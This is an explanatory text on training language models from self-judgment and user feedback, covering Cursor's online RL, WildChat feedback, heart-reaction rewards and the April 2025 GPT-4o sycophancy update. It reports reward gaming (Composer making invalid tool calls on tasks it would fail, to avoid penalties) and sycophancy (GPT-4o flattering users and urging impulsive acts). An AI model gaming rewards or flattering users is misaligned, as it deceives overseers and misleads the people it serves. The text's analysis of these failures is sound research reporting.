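With the larger model, 5% of the WebInstruct examples slightly outperformed the full collection. With the smaller model, R-Few achieved 71% of the full collection's improvement. This supervision is "minimal" only in relative terms, since 5% of WebInstruct is 11,600 examples, nearly as many as the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT.

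#### The gap that remains

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model can improve when its only outside information is a list of questions. The questions were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A knight couldn't say "B and I are both knaves", so if A says it, A is lying and B must be a knight. Adding people makes the puzzles harder, and software can generate the correct answers.

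In the simplest version, the model wrote several solutions, then judged each one repeatedly. If its judgments were consistent enough, the solution became a good or bad example for DPO. More elaborate versions let the model revise its solutions, repeated the process, or moved from easy puzzles to harder ones.

| Training of Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.0% |
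| Judging its own solutions | 40.7% |
| Revising them with its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Repeating the process | 44.1% |
| Moving from easy to hard puzzles | 44.8% |
| Training with the true answers | 53.3% |

The best self-training method closed 62% of the gap between the original model and one trained with true answers. Model size made a large difference. A version with 1 billion weights improved by only 0.6 points after judging its own solutions, because it made too many errors in judging them. A version with 12 billion reached 52.8% using its own feedback, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers, which suggests that a strong model can supply much of its own supervision, at least on these puzzles.

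Self-training can also help a model gain more from later training with true answers. The 4-billion-weight model reached 46.6% after one round of training with true answers, and 53.2% when a round of self-training came first. Some of that gain may come from the extra round. On more realistic reasoning tests, self-training improved scores modestly and sometimes lowered them. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training may bring out hidden abilities but doesn't reliably teach a model to solve much harder problems.

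### How much human work could disappear

One view is that people will eventually need only to set goals and check the results, which is roughly L4 on the ladder. However, Yang and colleagues list reliable rewards and valid tasks among the unsolved problems. Bai and colleagues similarly hoped that people could concentrate on a "small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight". This is more plausible given that larger models needed fewer human examples, or none, to match training with full supervision.

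The opposing view is that every substitute contains human judgments, which go out of date. A change in medical guidelines can make a physician's rubric wrong, and the AI judge will then apply the error to thousands of answers. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so an improving model needs a steady supply of harder ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each combination of model and judge against known answers, so the checks have to be repeated whenever either changes. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many systems that use AI feedback still keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

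The second view describes current systems better. But the two views are less opposed than they seem, because an audit is itself a set of human labels, and the practical question is how many it needs. Suppose an AI judge is wrong about 10% of the time, and a developer wants to measure this to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That takes about 860 randomly chosen items:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.1\times 0.9}{0.02^2}\approx 860$$

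At $2.78 per label, a monthly audit would cost about $29,000 a year, so everyday tasks could require little human work beyond setting goals and checking results. At $675 per label, the audit would cost about $7 million a year, slightly more than buying 10,000 medical labels. Accepting a margin of error of five percentage points would reduce this to about $1.1 million a year, but the developer could not then tell a judge that is wrong 7% of the time from one that is wrong 13% of the time.

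## Learning from users after release

Regular audits by experts can cost millions of dollars a year, but a company with a popular product already has users who rate its model's answers for free. If the model gives ten million answers a day and users rate one in a thousand, the company collects 10,000 labels daily. Buying that many labels at $2.78 each would cost $27,800 a day.

User feedback also stays up to date, because current users write the requests and a current model writes the answers. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two copies of Meta's social chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the copy trained on the newer prompts.

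But users aren't trained judges, and most of what they do isn't meant as a judgment at all.

### From a click to a training update

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is behavior that the developer interprets as a judgment, such as accepting a suggestion, editing it or rephrasing a question.

A reward model can learn from a user's choice between two answers as it would from any other preference comparison, though it may not learn much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered Lambert, in which the two answers had almost the same content.

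A thumbs-up concerns only one answer, so there is no losing answer to compare it with. Developers can use an algorithm designed for such labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or train a classifier to predict the reaction and use its prediction as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took the second approach with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in Meta's AI chatbot. Their classifier minimises

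$$\mathcal{L} = -s\log u - (1-s)\log(1-u)$$

where $u$ is the predicted probability of a heart, and $s$ is 1 if the user gave one and 0 otherwise. An answer that the user liked but didn't react to therefore counts as a negative example.

When a user edits a model's answer, the two versions form a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), with the user's version as the preferred one. If a user complains or rephrases the request, the developer can have the model rewrite its answer using that message, then treat the rewrite as the preferred version.

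Acceptance can become a reward directly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to make it suggest something only when the chance of acceptance, $p$, is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0, so the average reward for making a suggestion is

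$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so in the second case the model scores higher by making no suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other details.

Rejections are harder to interpret than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. Some of these rejections may only mean that the programmer was interrupted, for example by a phone call.

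### Cursor's update cycle

In September 2025, Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before if they typed the same amount. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

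By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The short cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy.

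Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor started counting those examples as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

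Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product than on a benchmark, because real users want their work done. But someone still has to notice the tricks, and Cursor caught the second one because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

Much of the feedback in a chat is in the user's next message. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% were praise.

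The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsatisfactory answers using this feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's past conversations into account. The model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on new answers that the model wrote without seeing the feedback raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounted for less than a third of the improvement. In a smaller test with ten human judges, the trained model beat the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

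Without a reward model to filter out poor examples, the raw feedback raised the score on the AI-judged test by only 2.5 points.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the rewriting step by using self-distillation, with the user's next message in place of a demonstration. The advantage of token $y_i$ in the model's answer is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}$$

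where $x$ is the conversation up to that answer and $o$ is the user's next message. In one example, the user wants a yes or no to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of those words from 0.6 to 0.1, its advantage is $\log(1/6)$, or −1.8, and training makes it less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

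The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and on a random sample of the same size:

| Test | Before training | Random conversations | Conversations with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 49.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 13.4 | 15.5 |

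The gains are small, but they required no annotator labels, and the answers in the conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ordinary SFT on those old answers lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

### Learning from people who work with agents

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) let people not only message an agent but also edit its output directly, change its plan and correct the rubric for judging the result. A language model also updated the rubric based on people's actions.

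Fifteen computer science doctoral students worked with agents on research paper abstracts, and 15 people with data analysis experience worked with agents on charts. Each person did 20 tasks, 600 in total. In each group, five people worked with an agent that kept written notes on what it had learned from them, five with an agent whose weights were updated after each task, and five with an agent that didn't adapt. The weight updates used DPO, with the finished work as the preferred output and the agent's first attempt as the rejected one.

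The table shows the share of the final rubric that the work satisfied. The adapted agent's score is for its first attempt, before the person had said anything about that task.

| What adapted, and the task | Unadapted agent | Adapted agent | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, abstracts | 81.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Notes, charts | 77.0% | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8% | 86.5% | 91.1% |
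| Weights, charts | 69.0% | 81.1% | 93.8% |

On 30 new tasks of each type, the adapted agents scored 2 to 5 points higher than unadapted ones.

Most of the useful information was outside the messages. In a separate test on charts, an agent that learned only from messages improved from 66.4% to 68.0%, while one that learned from everything people did reached 75.6%. Developers who record only written comments may therefore miss much of what they could learn from users.

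These recruits worked closely with an agent on 20 similar tasks, and ordinary users may be less patient. Only five people tested each arrangement. About 30% of each person's criteria were personal, meaning most others doing the same task didn't share them, so feedback that improves one person's agent won't always improve everyone's.

### Who gives feedback, and what they reward

Most people never rate an answer. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages from the chatbot they studied received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them when saying goodbye. A model trained on hearts therefore learns far more from friendly chats than from requests for help with a spreadsheet.

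Ratings can also misrepresent how satisfied users are overall. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 users are happy with an answer and 1% of them give it a thumbs-up, while 10% of the 1,000 unhappy users give it a thumbs-down. The company then sees more negative ratings (100) than positive ones (90). Cursor Tab largely avoids this problem because users accept or reject nearly every suggestion it shows.

Training on hearts did produce more hearts. Han and colleagues combined their classifier with reward models for helpfulness and safety, gave it three different weights, and tested the resulting models on real users:

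| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Training the model to earn hearts made it more cheerful, but it also sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, because answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

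The classifier worked well for measurement. Across ten model versions that hadn't been trained to earn hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts people gave. Problems arose when the classifier became a training target, which led to over-optimization.

Praise can indicate a safety failure. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections they studied. In examples they read, users praised the model for going along with inappropriate requests. People also seldom reward refusals, so Han and colleagues' classifier gave low scores to some justified ones.

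User satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but someone who asks about a drug dose usually can't tell a correct answer from a confidently stated wrong one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it expected to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

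The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

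Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account lists further changes:

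- Problems with a model's behavior or personality can now block a release, even if the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for flattery become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the ratings apart from the other changes, so the episode is weak evidence that the ratings alone caused the flattery. It is much stronger evidence of a problem in the release process. Short-term user approval was part of both the training reward and the case for release, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people too much.

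### Consent and manipulation

Users still give something up when they provide free feedback. WildChat made the exchange explicit by offering users free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. The exchange is less obvious when feedback is implicit, since a programmer who presses Tab to accept suggested code may not realise that the keypress also trains a model.

Conversations can also contain private information, including about people who never used the product. Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks that remove identifying details before annotators see a conversation or a model trains on it. These checks can miss combinations of details, such as a rare illness and the name of a small town, that may be enough to identify someone. If a company instead discards every sensitive conversation, its model learns less about health, money and relationships, where mistakes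 can do serious harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that collecting this data requires transparency, consent and proper oversight.

Some users will also try to manipulate the model's training. Because so few people give ratings, a small group can have a large influence. At Han and colleagues' rate, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, so a group that adds 500 would supply a third of the total. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the weight given to any one account. This may do little harm to quality, since Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from only ten.

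Learning quickly from each user makes a model easier to manipulate. In a simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted to one user's taste and beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. This is useful if only that user's copy changes, but risky if the updates reach everyone. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't tell an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behavior.

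### Why experts still have to check

Meta's social chatbots had millions of users, but Nie and colleagues still relied mainly on trained annotators. They found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two, the predicted chances that a user would give a thumbs-up and would continue the conversation, to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

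The team's only version that failed to improve engagement shows the value of also checking a model on a separate set of conversations. On conversations from ordinary users, a reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On internal conversations, from testers and content specialists, the figure was only 43.7%. The team released it anyway, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

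AI judges can't be relied on to sort good feedback from bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult questions. One error, for example, dropped a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then had models revise the answers with and without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

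In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected answer 80.9% of the time for Qwen but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. With real user feedback, the figures fell to 54% and 34%. These last two figures are less reliable because the AI's verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a person's (kappa of 0.24).

Jin and colleagues greatly improved their results with an automatic filter that discards any rewrite a reward model scores below the original answer. However, the filter could also discard corrections of mistakes that the reward model can't detect, which are often the most valuable corrections.

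Even accurate feedback may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person who asks may still want cheese. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample of real feedback, an AI model classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications they checked.

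User feedback can help experts find errors while checking fewer answers. Suppose 2% of a medical chatbot's answers contain a serious error, but the rate is 20% among answers that users gave a thumbs-down. To find 100 errors, physicians would have to check about 5,000 random answers or about 500 with a thumbs-down. At $675 per answer, that would cost about $3.4 million or $340,000, respectively. Physicians would also need to check some of the answers that users praised or ignored, because patients don't notice every error.
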